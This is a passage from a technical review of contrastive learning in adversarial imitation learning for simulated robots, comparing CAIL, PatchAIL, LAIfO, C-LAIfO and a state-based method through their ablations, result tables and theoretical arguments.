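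CAIL scores higher in all four rows, by 25 to 161 points, which suggests that its losses help beyond augmentation alone on this task. But the unaugmented baseline scores 602 here and 747 in the main results at 1 million steps, and the paper does not explain the difference. Relative to 602, random shifts improve GAIL by 74 points and CAIL gains 175, but relative to 747, the shifts hurt GAIL by 71 points and CAIL gains only 30.

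ContraD's advantage in image generation came mostly from tolerating strong augmentation. In the last row, however, CAIL lost 29% of its score when the random mixture replaced simple shifts, more than the 22% lost by shared-encoder GAIL.

In other experiments, augmentation substantially improved adversarial imitation from images. Giammarino and colleagues removed augmentation from LAIfO (Latent Adversarial Imitation from Observations), their shared-encoder method, which has no contrastive loss. Scores fell on all eight tasks they tested, from 960 to 541 on Walker Walk and from 618 to 198 on Walker Run. In the 2021 pretraining experiments, GAIL without augmentation failed completely on Finger Spin, as plain GAIL did in the CAIL paper.

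### No run with the replay loss alone

The main text of the CAIL paper doesn't report a run that adds only the SimCLR-style loss on replay data to shared-encoder GAIL with the same augmentation, which would be the direct way to measure that loss's value. Both versions of CAIL also include a loss that contrasts agent states with expert states, so the entire gain could come from that loss. PCIL already uses agent data in this second way.

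The closest available comparison is between PCIL and uncalibrated CAIL, which have similar expert-agent losses, though only CAIL has the replay loss. Uncalibrated CAIL averaged 64 points more than PCIL at 500,000 steps and 81 more at 1 million. Nearly all of the difference came from Cartpole Swingup, where PCIL collapsed. On the other eight tasks, uncalibrated CAIL averaged 368 and PCIL 358 at 500,000 steps, and 615 and 602 at 1 million.

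The replay loss seems to contribute little based on these numbers, but they don't isolate its effect. PCIL also computes its reward from similarity instead of a classifier, and either difference could hide the effect of the other. Comparing four versions of the same shared-encoder GAIL would separate the effects of the two contrastive losses: one version with neither loss, two with one loss each, and one with both.

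### One encoder for the reward and the policy

The policy seems to share an encoder with the discriminator, so the contrastive losses may change the policy's input too. Even a clear gain from these losses would therefore not show that they improve the discriminator.

Wang and colleagues do not state outright that the policy has no image encoder of its own, but the evidence is strong. The CAIL algorithm lists only one image encoder, and they specify that the policy's gradient does not update it, which would be unnecessary if the policy had a separate one. They also refer to the usual practice in visual reinforcement learning, where the policy and critic share an encoder, so the critic probably uses the same one. They do not specify in the main text whether the critic's loss helps train the encoder.

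CAIL could therefore improve in two ways. Its discriminator might give a more accurate reward, or its policy and critic might learn faster from better features without a more accurate reward. The second effect is plausible because CURL used a very similar loss on replay data and learned faster with a reward from the environment. PCIL as Huang and colleagues designed it avoids this ambiguity because its contrastive loss does not train the layers that the policy uses.

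Giving CAIL's policy a separate encoder would distinguish the two explanations. If the advantage remained, it would have to come from the reward. Another test, requiring less compute, would compare the learned reward with the true one on a fixed set of states. The simulator provides the true reward, so this would need only saved discriminators, not new training runs.

CAIL and shared-encoder GAIL may also differ in how the encoder learns. Usually, only the critic's loss trains a shared encoder, and the discriminator uses the resulting features. Giammarino and colleagues do the same in LAIfO, blocking the discriminator's gradient so that the features do not favour either side of the adversarial game. In CAIL, the discriminator's loss does train the encoder. *Off-policy Imitation Learning from Visual Inputs* (2021) also controls which gradients reach the encoder, combining this with augmentation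 to stabilise training, and reports expert-level results on the same suite.

Sharing an encoder improved the CAIL results more than contrastive learning did. At 1 million steps, the shared encoder raised GAIL's average score from 85 to 538, and adding contrastive learning raised it by another 126 points. But plain GAIL was an unusually weak baseline. At 500,000 steps, it averaged 107 on the seven tasks common to the CAIL and PatchAIL papers, while a discriminator with its own encoder averaged 556 in the PatchAIL experiments. That discriminator used augmentation and a gradient penalty. It became unstable later in training, and its score on Finger Spin fell from 547 to 110 by 1 million steps, so sharing an encoder may still help with stability.

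### What the attention maps add

The only direct examination of the discriminator is a comparison of Grad-CAM saliency maps for CAIL and PCIL on two tasks after 1 million steps. Both methods' maps highlighted the robot's joints, but CAIL's covered them more completely. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that CAIL better captures differences between visual states, which would explain its higher scores.

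The maps are weak evidence for that explanation. They cover only two tasks, and the paper gives no numerical measure of how well they cover the joints. A discriminator can also respond to the right part of an image and still give the wrong reward. For example, one that responds to a knee may reward its angle in a fall as much as its angle in a stride. In PCIL's original design, the reward is a similarity rather than a classifier's output, so the two maps may not explain the same kind of decision.

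The PatchAIL paper applied Grad-CAM to discriminators for seven tasks and reports that most of the maps were hard to interpret. However, a shared encoder focused more on the robot and less on the background than a separate one. Some of the good coverage in CAIL's maps could therefore come from sharing the encoder rather than from the contrastive loss.

### PatchAIL: slower training, higher final scores

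PatchAIL addresses the same problem as CAIL by changing the discriminator's output. Its convolutional network produces a 39 × 39 grid of probabilities instead of one probability for the whole image. Each probability depends on a 22 × 22 pixel region of the 84 × 84 image. The loss trains every output to distinguish expert from agent, and the agent's reward is the average over the grid. Two variants also measure how closely the pattern across the grid matches the expert's. PatchAIL-W multiplies the reward by this measure, and PatchAIL-B adds it as a bonus.

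PatchAIL's discriminator works directly on pixels, which takes a lot of computation. On Cartpole Swingup, Wang and colleagues found that PatchAIL needed nearly twice the training time and GPU memory of GAIL. They then compared PatchAIL with CAIL on five tasks, giving both methods the time CAIL took to complete 1 million steps, and CAIL performed better. If CAIL needs little more computation than GAIL, as they maintain, PatchAIL would have completed only about half as many steps as CAIL in that time.

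The CAIL paper compares final scores only in its supplementary material. The original PatchAIL experiments give some indication of how the scores compare, since they share seven tasks with the CAIL paper and also used five seeds. The table shows the averages over those tasks.

| Method | 500,000 steps | 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| CAIL | 613 | 754 |
| PatchAIL | 569 | 777 |
| PatchAIL-W | 593 | 774 |
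| PatchAIL-B | 570 | 803 |

CAIL was slightly ahead at 500,000 steps, but all three versions of PatchAIL were ahead at 1 million. At that point, the basic version beat CAIL on six of the seven tasks, losing only on Cheetah Run. CAIL's advantage over PatchAIL is therefore that it needs less computation. That can matter a great deal in practice, but it does not show that contrastive learning produces a better imitator in the end.

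A method can also train faster than PatchAIL without a contrastive loss. Giammarino and colleagues measured how long LAIfO and PatchAIL-W took to reach 75% of the expert's score. On the 11 tasks where they could compare the two, LAIfO took between 15% and 90% of PatchAIL-W's time. It also had the higher final score on nine of 13 tasks.

LAIfO's scores are at least as good as CAIL's on the tasks where the amount of training is similar. On Finger Spin, LAIfO averaged 926 after 1 million frames, and CAIL scored 785 after 1 million steps. At the same points in training, LAIfOled by 873 to 837 on Cartpole Swingup, 961 to 831 on Walker Stand, 960 to 938 on Walker Walk and 800 to 777 on Hopper Stand. The two studies used different experts, and LAIfO had 100 demonstrations per task, but the number of demonstrations may matter little. On Walker Run, where the expert scored 640, Giammarino and colleagues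 found that LAIfO reached 612 with one demonstration and 621 with 100.

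## Contrastive learning on agent rollouts without images

CAIL's results don't show whether contrastive learning improved the reward or the policy's inputs. In *Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Jung, Lee and Yoon, 2024), the policy receives the robot's physical state directly and only the discriminator uses encoders, so a contrastive loss can help the agent only by changing its reward.

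Their aim was to imitate an expert from very few demonstrations. The main tests used 100 expert state-action pairs, less than one full episode.

### How training works

One encoder turns the state into a vector, another does the same for the action, and the discriminator receives both vectors. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The current policy collects 5,000 state-action pairs.
2. An on-policy algorithm updates the policy, using the reward from the discriminator.
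3. The encoders train on the new agent pairs with three self-supervised losses.
4. The encoders and the discriminator train on GAIL's usual loss, with the same agent pairs and the demonstrations.

Each iteration starts with new pairs, so the method has no replay buffer. A run takes 5,000 iterations (25 million environment steps) on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, two simulated two-legged robots, and 8,000 iterations (40 million steps) on Ant, a four-legged one.

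PCIL and CAIL both contrast agent states with expert states. The self-supervised losses here use only agent data, so they need no assumption about how expert-like each state is.

### Predicting the next state

The first of the three losses is an InfoNCE loss on predictions. A small network, the forward model, receives the vectors for the current state and action, plus some random noise, and predicts the vector for the next state. The prediction is the anchor, and the vector for the state that really came next is the positive. The current and next states of every other transition in the batch are the negatives. With a batch of 256, each prediction has 510 negatives. (The printed formula leaves the positive out of the denominator, so the loss can fall below zero, but minimising it still favours the right state.)

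To pick out the right state, the encoder has to represent whatever determines the robot's next movement, such as its velocity. But consecutive states are so similar that a forward model that just copied the current state's vector would often be close enough to pick out the right one. The loss rarely penalises this copying because the current state of the same transition is not among the negatives.

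Some negatives are also wrong. Each transition ends in the state where the next one begins, so if a batch contains both, that state is both a positive and a negative for the first transition's prediction. If batches are random draws from the 5,000 pairs, this affects about 5% of predictions.

### Swapping features instead of altering images

The other two losses compare each state and action with an altered copy. Image augmentations can't produce these copies because each position in a list of joint readings has a fixed meaning. A camera image shifted by a few pixels still shows the same posture, but shifting the list by one place would put the knee's angle where the ankle's belongs. Jung and colleagues note that image techniques applied to such data may produce samples that are unrealistic or hardly differ from the original.

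They instead replace some of a sample's numbers with those of another sample in the batch. The table shows made-up states of a walking robot, where the knee angle and speed are the numbers to replace.

| | Torso height | Torso tilt | Knee angle | Ankle angle | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 1.20 | 0.05 | −0.60 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| State B | 1.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| State C | 1.25 | 0.00 | −0.90 | 0.10 | 2.4 |
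| A after a swap with B | 1.20 | 0.05 | **−0.20** | 0.30 | **1.5** |
| A with separate draws | 1.20 | 0.05 | **−0.20** | 0.30 | **2.4** |

After the swap, every number comes from the same position in a real state, and the two new numbers occurred together in B. The last row follows *SCARF* (Bahri, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), which draws each replacement separately, so one copy can mix many samples. Jung and colleagues argue that a mixture of only two is more realistic.

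A swap can still produce an impossible state. For example, combining B's knee angle with A's torso height might put the foot below the floor. As with altered images, the encoder also learns to ignore whatever the swap changes, even if it matters for the task.

Jung and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the replacements on Ant, with 100 expert pairs. They measured how varied the altered states were and how many were outliers relative to the states the agent had visited.

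| Replacement | Score | Variance | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number | 4,264 ± 244 | 0.77 | 90% |
| Average for that position | 4,482 ± 127 | 0.76 | 6% |
| Separate draws | 4,459 ± 128 | 0.84 | 26% |
| Swap | 4,555 ± 163 | 0.84 | 11% |

The swap gives varied copies with few outliers, but it beat the average by only 73 points, well within the spread between runs. Random numbers made nearly every copy an outlier and still scored slightly higher than plain GAIL's 4,198. Realistic copies therefore seem to matter less than you would expect from the argument for swapping.

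Bahri and colleagues had already tested almost the same swap, which they called joint sampling, when pretraining classifiers on 69 tabular datasets, and found that separate draws generally worked better.

### Why states and actions have different losses

For states, the loss is the squared distance between the vectors for the original and the copy. An encoder that gave every state the same vector would reduce this loss to zero, but it would fail to predict the next state, so the InfoNCE loss keeps the state encoder from collapsing.

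The action encoder has less protection, because the current state matters more than the action for predicting the next state. Jung and colleagues therefore train it with the loss from Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, which discourages collapse without using negatives:

L = Σ (1 − C_ii)² + λ Σ C_ij²

C_ij is the correlation, across the batch, between component i of the original's vector and component j of the copy's. The second sum covers all pairs with i ≠ j, and λ sets its weight. The first term pushes matching components toward a correlation of 1, which a constant component can't reach. The second term pushes different components toward a correlation of 0, so they don't all carry the same information. When Zbontar and colleagues trained image encoders with this loss, accuracy on ImageNet was 71.4% with both terms, 57.3% with only the first and 0.1% with only the second.

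(The formula in Jung and colleagues' paper subtracts the second term, which would reward redundant components. Their description of the loss has it the right way round.)

### Results with 100 expert pairs

The scores below are averages over three runs.

| Task | Cloning | GAIL | Jung and colleagues | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 932 | 4,198 ± 73 | 4,555 ± 163 | 4,787 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,875 | 2,035 ± 2,385 | 5,416 ± 204 | 5,455 |
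| Walker2d | 536 | 3,513 ± 173 | 3,528 ± 131 | 3,685 |
| Mean | 1,114 | 3,249 | 4,499 | 4,643 |

The abstract reports a 39% improvement over existing AIL methods, based on the mean rising from GAIL's 3,249 to 4,499. HalfCheetah accounts for about 90% of that increase and Walker2d for less than half a percent. The improvement on Ant and Walker2d together is 5%.

GAIL's result on HalfCheetah also varied enormously between runs. One run near 5,400 and two near 350 would produce the mean and spread in the table, so GAIL may have matched the new method once and failed twice. (Jung and colleagues call the spreads standard errors, but some are too large for that. With 10 expert pairs, their method has a mean of 2,788 on HalfCheetah and a spread of 3,454. If that were a standard error, at least one run would have scored 6,242 or more, far above the expert. The spreads are more likely standard deviations.)

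The new method's main advantage on this task is therefore probably reliability. Its runs with 20 and 50 expert pairs averaged 5,382 and 5,411 with small spreads, which supports this. However, three runs are too few to show how often GAIL fails.

HalfCheetah may nonetheless be the most informative of the three tasks, because its episodes don't end early and its reward therefore has to indicate how to run. Episodes on Ant and Walker2d end when the robot falls, so GAIL's bias toward longer episodes rewards an agent just for staying upright. On tasks of this kind, Orsini and colleagues found that GAIL's reward performed much better than the alternatives unless they corrected for this bias, and they concluded that the bias accounted for much of the learning.

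A shortage of demonstrations may not explain GAIL's poor result on HalfCheetah. Jung and colleagues also tested 2IWIL, a 2019 method that weights each demonstration in the discriminator's loss by its estimated quality. With 25 expert pairs and 75 worse ones, 2IWIL scored 4,573 on HalfCheetah, more than twice GAIL's score with 100 expert pairs.

Adding the new encoders and losses to 2IWIL improved all three tasks:

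| Method, with 25 expert and 75 worse pairs | Ant | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2IWIL | 478 ± 160 | 4,573 ± 194 | 1,982 ± 990 |
| 2IWIL with the new encoders and losses | 3,765 ± 241 | 5,217 ± 30 | 3,040 ± 296 |

These gains are better evidence for the method than the 39% figure because they don't depend on one unstable baseline. But manifold mixup, a simpler technique that trains the discriminator on blends of good and poor demonstrations, raised the Walker2d score further, to 3,436.

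Jung and colleagues also varied the number of expert pairs. With 20, the method still scored 4,286 on Ant and 3,413 on Walker2d. Reducing the number from 100 to 10 lowered its scores by 37% on Ant, 49% on HalfCheetah and 14% on Walker2d. They ran GAIL on these tasks only with 100 pairs, so the results don't show whether the method's advantage grows with fewer demonstrations.

The comparison covers seven earlier methods but omits at least one designed for very little expert data. In *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020) compute a reward from the agent's distance to the demonstrations, without a discriminator or a contrastive loss. They kept only every 20th transition of a single demonstration, or about 50 pairs from a 1,000-step episode. With these, the method reached near-optimal performance on Humanoid, a harder simulated robot, within 2.5 million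 environment steps. They also tested it on Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with 1 million steps each. Imitation from so few pairs therefore does not require contrastive learning, and Jung and colleagues' method uses far more interaction with the environment.

### What each loss contributes

Unlike the main text of the CAIL paper, Jung and colleagues report a run that adds only a contrastive loss on agent data, again with 100 expert pairs:

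| Losses added to GAIL | Ant | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,198 ± 73 | 2,035 ± 2,385 | 3,513 ± 173 |
| InfoNCE only | 3,330 ± 513 | 2,330 ± 3,741 | 3,525 ± 17 |
| Swap losses only | 2,244 ± 209 | 592 ± 550 | 1,029 ± 15 |
| Both | 4,555 ± 163 | 5,416 ± 204 | 3,528 ± 131 |

The InfoNCE loss alone lowered the Ant score by 21% and made almost no difference on Walker2d. Its small gain on HalfCheetah is weak evidence of improvement because the scores varied so widely. The swap losses alone lowered the score on every task, by 71% on two of them.

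The complete method scores 4,555 on Ant, much more than the roughly 1,375 it would score if the two effects simply added up. Jung and colleagues explain this by saying that the InfoNCE loss preserves information about how states change over time, while the swap losses remove irrelevant detail.

Collapse may also explain much of the pattern, in which case the InfoNCE loss might help mainly by preventing it. Without the InfoNCE loss, only the discriminator's loss stops the state encoder from giving every state the same vector, and the squared-error loss has a weight of 100. Testing this would require a run that prevents collapse in some other way, such as with the Barlow Twins loss, and leaves out next-state prediction. Jung and colleagues tried Barlow Twins on states, but they used it to replace the squared error and kept the InfoNCE loss.

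### Choice of loss and corruption rate

The remaining ablations used only Ant, with 50 expert pairs and 50 worse ones. The first changed the loss for predicting the next state:

| Loss for next-state prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| InfoNCE, as in SimCLR | 4,385 ± 49 |
| Barlow Twins | 3,603 ± 1,165 |
| Squared error | 2,793 ± 99 |
| BYOL | 752 ± 51 |

BYOL, like squared error, has no negatives. It treats one of the two vectors as a fixed target, so the gradient changes only the other. InfoNCE was clearly better than BYOL and squared error, but its comparison with Barlow Twins is less certain because Barlow Twins varied so much between runs. Bahri and colleagues found a similar ordering on tabular data, where Barlow Twins and another alternative at best nearly matched InfoNCE.

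Jung and colleagues then used Ant to test all 25 combinations of five losses for the swapped states and five for the swapped actions. Scores ranged from −627 to 4,385, and they adopted the best combination. Choosing the losses this way gives the method some advantage on Ant, but less on HalfCheetah, where most of the headline gain arose.

The method is also sensitive to how much of each sample it replaces:

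| Share of state replaced | Share of action replaced | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 4,385 ± 49 |
| 20% | 20% | 4,283 ± 171 |
| 30% | 20% | 4,207 ± 503 |
| 40% | 20% | 4,127 ± 452 |
| Varies up to 50% | 20% | 3,546 ± 488 |
| Varies up to 50% | 50% | 2,426 ± 66 |
| Varies up to 50% | Varies up to 50% | 561 ± 327 |

At the best setting, a swap replaces 11 of the 111 numbers in Ant's state and one of the eight in its action. Performance falls slowly as the share of the state replaced rises to 40%, but replacing half of the action hurts it much more. By contrast, Bahri and colleagues found that performance stayed stable when 50% to 80% of each sample was replaced. Replacing half of Ant's action leaves only four of the original numbers, which may be too few to recognise it.

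The amount of corruption alone doesn't explain the last row. A share that varies up to 50% replaces less of the action on average than a fixed 50%, yet it scores far lower. Jung and colleagues conclude that a fixed rate is better than a range, but they don't explain why.

### The argument from learning theory

Jung and colleagues motivate the method with a bound from statistical learning theory. For a classifier trained on M examples, it has the form

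expected error ≤ training error + O( ((VC − log δ) / M)^ξ )

The bound holds with probability 1 − δ, and ξ lies between 0.5 and 1. VC, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, measures the flexibility of a family of classifiers as the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. If the log δ term is small, halving VC tightens the second term as much as doubling the number of examples, which is useful when there are only 100 expert pairs.

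The argument then has three steps:

1. Training the encoder to ignore distortions lowers the VC dimension, which tightens the bound.
2. The same training may remove useful information, so the best classifier on the new features may be worse on the original problem.
3. A contrastive loss keeps informative features in the encoder, which reduces this mismatch.

This intuition is reasonable, and the ablation fits part of it, since the swap losses did badly without the InfoNCE loss. But the first step is unproven. The VC dimension depends on all the functions a network could represent, and an extra loss only changes which of them training selects. Jung and colleagues support the step with an approximation and an analogy to another type of classifier, and do not calculate how much the dimension falls. Their discriminator also has more than 20,000 weights, so its VC dimension is probably far above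 100, which would make the second term too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

The third step assumes a perfectly trained contrastive encoder. It also assumes that each positive pair consists of two distorted versions of one input, but the method's InfoNCE loss compares a predicted state with the state that followed.

The bound also covers classifying samples from a fixed distribution, but in AIL the agent's distribution changes at every iteration, partly in response to the discriminator. Even a discriminator that classifies new samples accurately may give a poor reward, for instance by giving nearly the same low value to every agent state.

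The most plausible part of the argument is that a discriminator with only 100 expert pairs may memorise them and give too little reward to other expert-like behaviour. Better features could reduce this problem. Jung and colleagues could have tested this by measuring the discriminator's output on held-out expert pairs, but they report only the agent's final scores.

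## C-LAIfO: expert videos that look different from the agent's world

CAIL assumes that the expert's videos and the agent's camera images come from the same setting. Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2024) drop this assumption in *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning*. They study visual mismatch, where the expert and agent have the same body, actions and physics but their images differ, for example in lighting or background. Their method, C-LAIfO, extends their earlier method, LAIfO, by adding an InfoNCE loss on the agent's replay data. They presented it at the robotics conference ICRA in May 2025.

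### How a mismatch ruins the reward

A difference in lighting can make the discriminator accurate but its reward useless. If every expert video is darker than anything the agent's camera records, an ideal discriminator outputs 0 for every agent image, so the GAIL reward is 0 whether the robot is walking or lying on the floor.

Żołna and colleagues produced this failure on purpose in a simulated block-lifting task by changing the colour of the expert's gripper. GAIL got worse even though it trained on augmented images, but their method, TRAIL, still solved the task. TRAIL trains the discriminator not to distinguish between the early frames of expert and agent episodes. Neither has done much of the task by then, so any difference between those frames is irrelevant to it.

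Cetin and Celiktutan (2021), in *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints*, measured how much a difference in appearance hurts imitation on Reacher, a simulated arm that has to reach a target. They scaled scores so that random behaviour gets 0 and the expert gets 1. An agent trained with their discriminator, without special constraints, scored 0.99 when its world looked the same as the expert's and 0.20 when the two differed only in appearance.

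Their remedy, DisentanGAIL, limits the mutual information between the encoder's vector and a label for the world that the image came from. Mutual information measures how much the vector reveals about the label, and a label with two equally likely values contains 1 bit. DisentanGAIL has two constraints:

- **On demonstrations and agent data**, the vector must reveal less than 1 bit (0.99 in practice).
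- **On random behaviour recorded in both worlds**, it must reveal almost nothing, because only appearance differs there.

The first constraint looks very loose, because a vector that identifies the right world 99.9% of the time still carries only 0.989 bits. Yet this constraint alone raised the Reacher score from 0.20 to 0.59, and adding the second raised it to 0.89. But the second constraint requires recordings of random behaviour from the expert's world, which demonstration sets do not normally include.

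### From LAIfO to C-LAIfO

LAIfO's policy, critic and discriminator share one encoder, which is trained only on the critic's loss. The encoder maps a short stack of consecutive frames to a vector. The discriminator receives the vectors for two consecutive time steps, so it classifies movements and not just postures.

LAIfO is a strong starting point, and *Videos are Sample-Efficient Supervisions* (2025) still credited it with state-of-the-art performance in imitating videos on the DeepMind Control Suite. In the LAIfO paper, Giammarino and colleagues mentioned contrastive learning as another way to train the encoder, but found that stacked frames and augmentation worked well without it. They said the method's main limitation was its assumption that the expert and agent share an environment.

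C-LAIfO repeats these steps:

1. The policy acts, and the algorithm stores the agent's frames and actions in the replay buffer.
2. The algorithm draws 256 stacks of three frames from the buffer and makes two randomly altered views of each. The encoder takes a gradient step on the InfoNCE loss.
3. The discriminator trains on GAIL's usual loss, using the vectors of unaltered expert and agent frames. Its gradient does not reach the encoder.
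4. The critics and the encoder train together on altered agent frames. The reward still comes from the unaltered ones.
5. The policy trains on altered agent frames, without changing the encoder.

C-LAIfO uses the same SimCLR-style contrastive loss that CAIL applies to agent states. It has no second loss that contrasts agent with expert, and it does not train its encoder directly on expert frames. The demonstrations influence the encoder only through the reward that the critics learn to predict.

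C-LAIfO uses a temperature of 1, which makes the loss unusually insensitive to differences in similarity. With 510 negatives, the loss is 6.24 if the encoder gives every pair the same similarity, and still 5.24 if the two views match perfectly and all negatives have a similarity of 0. The loss pushes away a negative identical to the anchor only 2.7 times as strongly as one with a similarity of 0, whereas at PCIL's temperature of 0.07 the ratio is more than a million. C-LAIfO's loss therefore mostly pulls matching views together and does little to single out hard negatives. This suits its purpose of making the encoder ignore the alterations.

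### Why altering only the agent's frames can be enough

Suppose the agent's frames have an average brightness of 100, and the expert's frames show the same scene at 60. The algorithm makes each view by multiplying an agent frame's brightness by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, so one view of a frame might have a brightness of 60 and the other 140. The loss pulls the two views' vectors together. Because brightness varies at random, it doesn't help the encoder tell one frame from another.

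An encoder that has learned to ignore brightness differences between 50 and 150 should give the expert's frame at 60 nearly the same vector as an agent frame at 100 with the same posture. The discriminator then has to compare behaviour, even though the contrastive loss never used an expert frame. If the expert's frames had a brightness of 10, outside the range of the alterations, this training would not ensure that the vectors match.

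LAIfO's critic can also train on frames with altered brightness, but this may not be enough to remove brightness from the vector, because the critic's loss only requires the right estimate of future reward. If one component of the vector encodes brightness, the critic can learn to give it no weight, which leaves the component available to the discriminator. The contrastive loss compares the vectors themselves, so it penalises the component directly. This explanation would account for Giammarino and colleagues' results, but they don't test it.

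LAIfO's theoretical guarantee also extends to visual mismatch. The same bound on the difference between the expert's and agent's returns holds if the vector depends only on information that both worlds share and still captures everything relevant about the state. The proof assumes an encoder that produces such a vector. The contrastive loss encourages the first property but does not guarantee either.

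### Results under two mismatches

The main tests used one simulated robot, 100 expert episodes and six random seeds. The "Light" test changed the lighting, and C-LAIfO's image alterations changed only brightness. The "Full" test had a broader mismatch, and the alterations also changed contrast, saturation and hue, and included greyscale, blur and inverted colours. LAIfO and PatchAIL, which judges patches of the image separately, received the same alterations. The table gives mean final scores and standard deviations.

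| Method | Light, 1 million steps | Full, 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| C-LAIfO | 895 ± 37 | 509 ± 235 |
| LAIfO with augmentation | 65 ± 63 | 206 ± 210 |
| PatchAIL with augmentation | 18 ± 6 | 122 ± 67 |
| DisentanGAIL | 28 ± 9 | 31 ± 13 |

The Light result is convincing, and it provides a kind of comparison that the main CAIL results lack, because C-LAIfO differs from the augmented baseline mainly by a contrastive loss on replay data. The policy uses the same encoder, so the gain could in principle come from better features for control. But LAIfO controls similar robots well when there is no mismatch, so its failure here probably comes from the reward.

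The Full result is less certain. The difference between C-LAIfO and LAIfO is 303 points, with a standard error of about 129 if the deviations are across the six seeds. C-LAIfO is probably better, but some of its runs must have ended far below 509. Both tests also use the same robot, so they provide little evidence of how the gains vary between tasks.

DisentanGAIL's scores are surprisingly low given the results in its own paper. One reason may be that only its discriminator uses the invariant features. The policy in Cetin and Celiktutan's training formula receives the physical state, whereas C-LAIfO's agent has to learn control from images as well.

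DisentanGAIL also did badly in a harder setting, where expert and agent have different bodies. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) paired simulated robots such as a walker and a cheetah in *Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations*. DisentanGAIL scored at most 0.50 on any of six pairings, while their method, DIFF-IL, scored between 1.04 and 4.54. DIFF-IL aligns the two worlds' features with adversarial and image-reconstruction losses, not a contrastive one. Kim and colleagues did not test C-LAIfO, which assumes the bodies are the same.

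### What C-LAIfO needs in order to work

Giammarino and colleagues changed one part of C-LAIfO at a time under two lighting mismatches, with 1 million steps and six seeds. The expert scored 950. They tested the three weakest versions only on the easier mismatch.

| Version | Easier mismatch | Harder mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| C-LAIfO, brightness changes | 808 ± 269 | 768 ± 231 |
| BYOL instead of InfoNCE | 707 ± 337 | 142 ± 124 |
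| No critic gradient to the encoder | 49 ± 9 | not tested |
| All alterations | 97 ± 53 | not tested |
| No alterations | 113 ± 25 | not tested |

Even the complete method was not fully reliable. For example, five runs near 918 and one near 260 would produce its first score and spread. On the easier mismatch, BYOL, which uses no negatives, did about as well as InfoNCE given that spread, but it did much worse on the harder one.

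Without the critic's gradient, the contrastive loss alone trains the encoder, and the agent learns almost nothing. Features that distinguish frames while ignoring brightness were evidently not enough for control in this setting. Giammarino and colleagues attribute the difference to information about progress toward the goal, which the critic needs to predict reward.

The version without alterations fails for a different reason. Its two views are identical, so every encoder matches them perfectly. The loss therefore only pushes different frames apart and doesn't train the encoder to ignore brightness.

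The version with all alterations, which failed, added random crops and horizontal and vertical flips to the colour changes. Flips, like rotations, teach the encoder to ignore orientation and direction of movement, which the task may depend on. The colour changes in the Full test were also broad, yet C-LAIfO could still learn with them, so the failure is not a general argument against broad augmentation. A run on the same lighting mismatch with every colour change but no flips or crops would have shown whether the failure came from the flips and crops or from the breadth of the augmentation.

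Giammarino and colleagues also tried altering the frames that the discriminator receives, but training became unstable and performance fell. In the 2021 GAIL experiments, altering the discriminator's inputs greatly improved some scores. The results may differ because the GAIL discriminator trained its own encoder, which could learn to cope with the alterations. C-LAIfO's discriminator can't change the encoder, so any effect of the alterations that remains in the vectors adds noise to its inputs. Giammarino and colleagues similarly say they leave the frames unaltered because the algorithm uses the encoder at this stage without training it.

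### Evidence from the vectors

To examine the encoder directly, Giammarino and colleagues recorded a good policy and a random policy in both the expert's and the agent's world. They plotted the encoder's vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. In the plots for the Light test, C-LAIfO grouped vectors by behaviour across the two worlds, while LAIfO did not, with or without augmentation.

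This is more informative than final scores alone, because it shows that appearance has less effect on the vectors the discriminator receives. PCA is also easier to interpret than t-SNE, since each axis is a fixed direction in the original space. But the plots show only the two directions with the most variation, while a discriminator can use any direction, including one in which the two worlds differ slightly but consistently. Training a classifier to identify the world from the good policy's vectors would test for such a difference, and an accuracy near 50% would be strong evidence that the encoder had removed it.

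Giammarino and colleagues also applied the encoder from the Full test to images with an appearance that was not in its training data. They found that the plotted vectors again grouped by behaviour, but they report no imitation scores for this appearance, so it is unclear whether an agent could learn from such videos.

### Hand tasks with a sparse reward

In the Adroit tasks, a simulated robotic hand opens a door, hammers a nail or turns a pen. Giammarino and colleagues added the discriminator's reward to the sparse task reward, which rarely signals progress. They had already combined the two rewards in the LAIfO paper to speed up learning on a simulated humanoid. In the Adroit tests, the policy also received the hand's sensor readings, but the demonstrations contained only video.

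The scores are means and standard deviations over ten seeds after 4 million steps.

| Task and mismatch | Task reward + LAIfO | Task reward + C-LAIfO | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door, lighting | 106 ± 75 | 165 ± 6 | 170 |
| Door, colour | 96 ± 80 | 160 ± 12 | 170 |
| Hammer, lighting | 181 ± 4 | 183 ± 1 | 184 |
| Hammer, colour | 103 ± 86 | 178 ± 11 | 184 |
| Pen, lighting | 59 ± 12 | 64 ± 6 | 73 |
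| Pen, colour | 59 ± 5 | 62 ± 7 | 73 |

C-LAIfO has the higher mean in every row, but only three of the differences are large. In those three, LAIfO's wide spread suggests that it succeeded in some runs. On the door with changed lighting, for example, six runs near 165 and four near 17 would give roughly the reported numbers. C-LAIfO does better there mostly because it succeeds consistently.

These results support contrastive learning less directly than the Light test does. The baseline is standard LAIfO, and Giammarino and colleagues don't say whether it received the same brightness or colour changes as C-LAIfO, so those changes may account for some of the gain. The comparison also has no agent that learns from the sparse reward alone, so it doesn't show how much the videos help.

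### The alterations have to suit the mismatch

Giammarino and colleagues identify this dependence as C-LAIfO's main limitation. Someone has to know, or guess, how the expert's videos differ from the agent's images, and then choose alterations that cover the difference without hiding anything the task requires, which is hard for some mismatches. They suggest using generative models to produce the alterations, or finding losses that depend less on augmentation. They tested C-LAIfO only in simulation.

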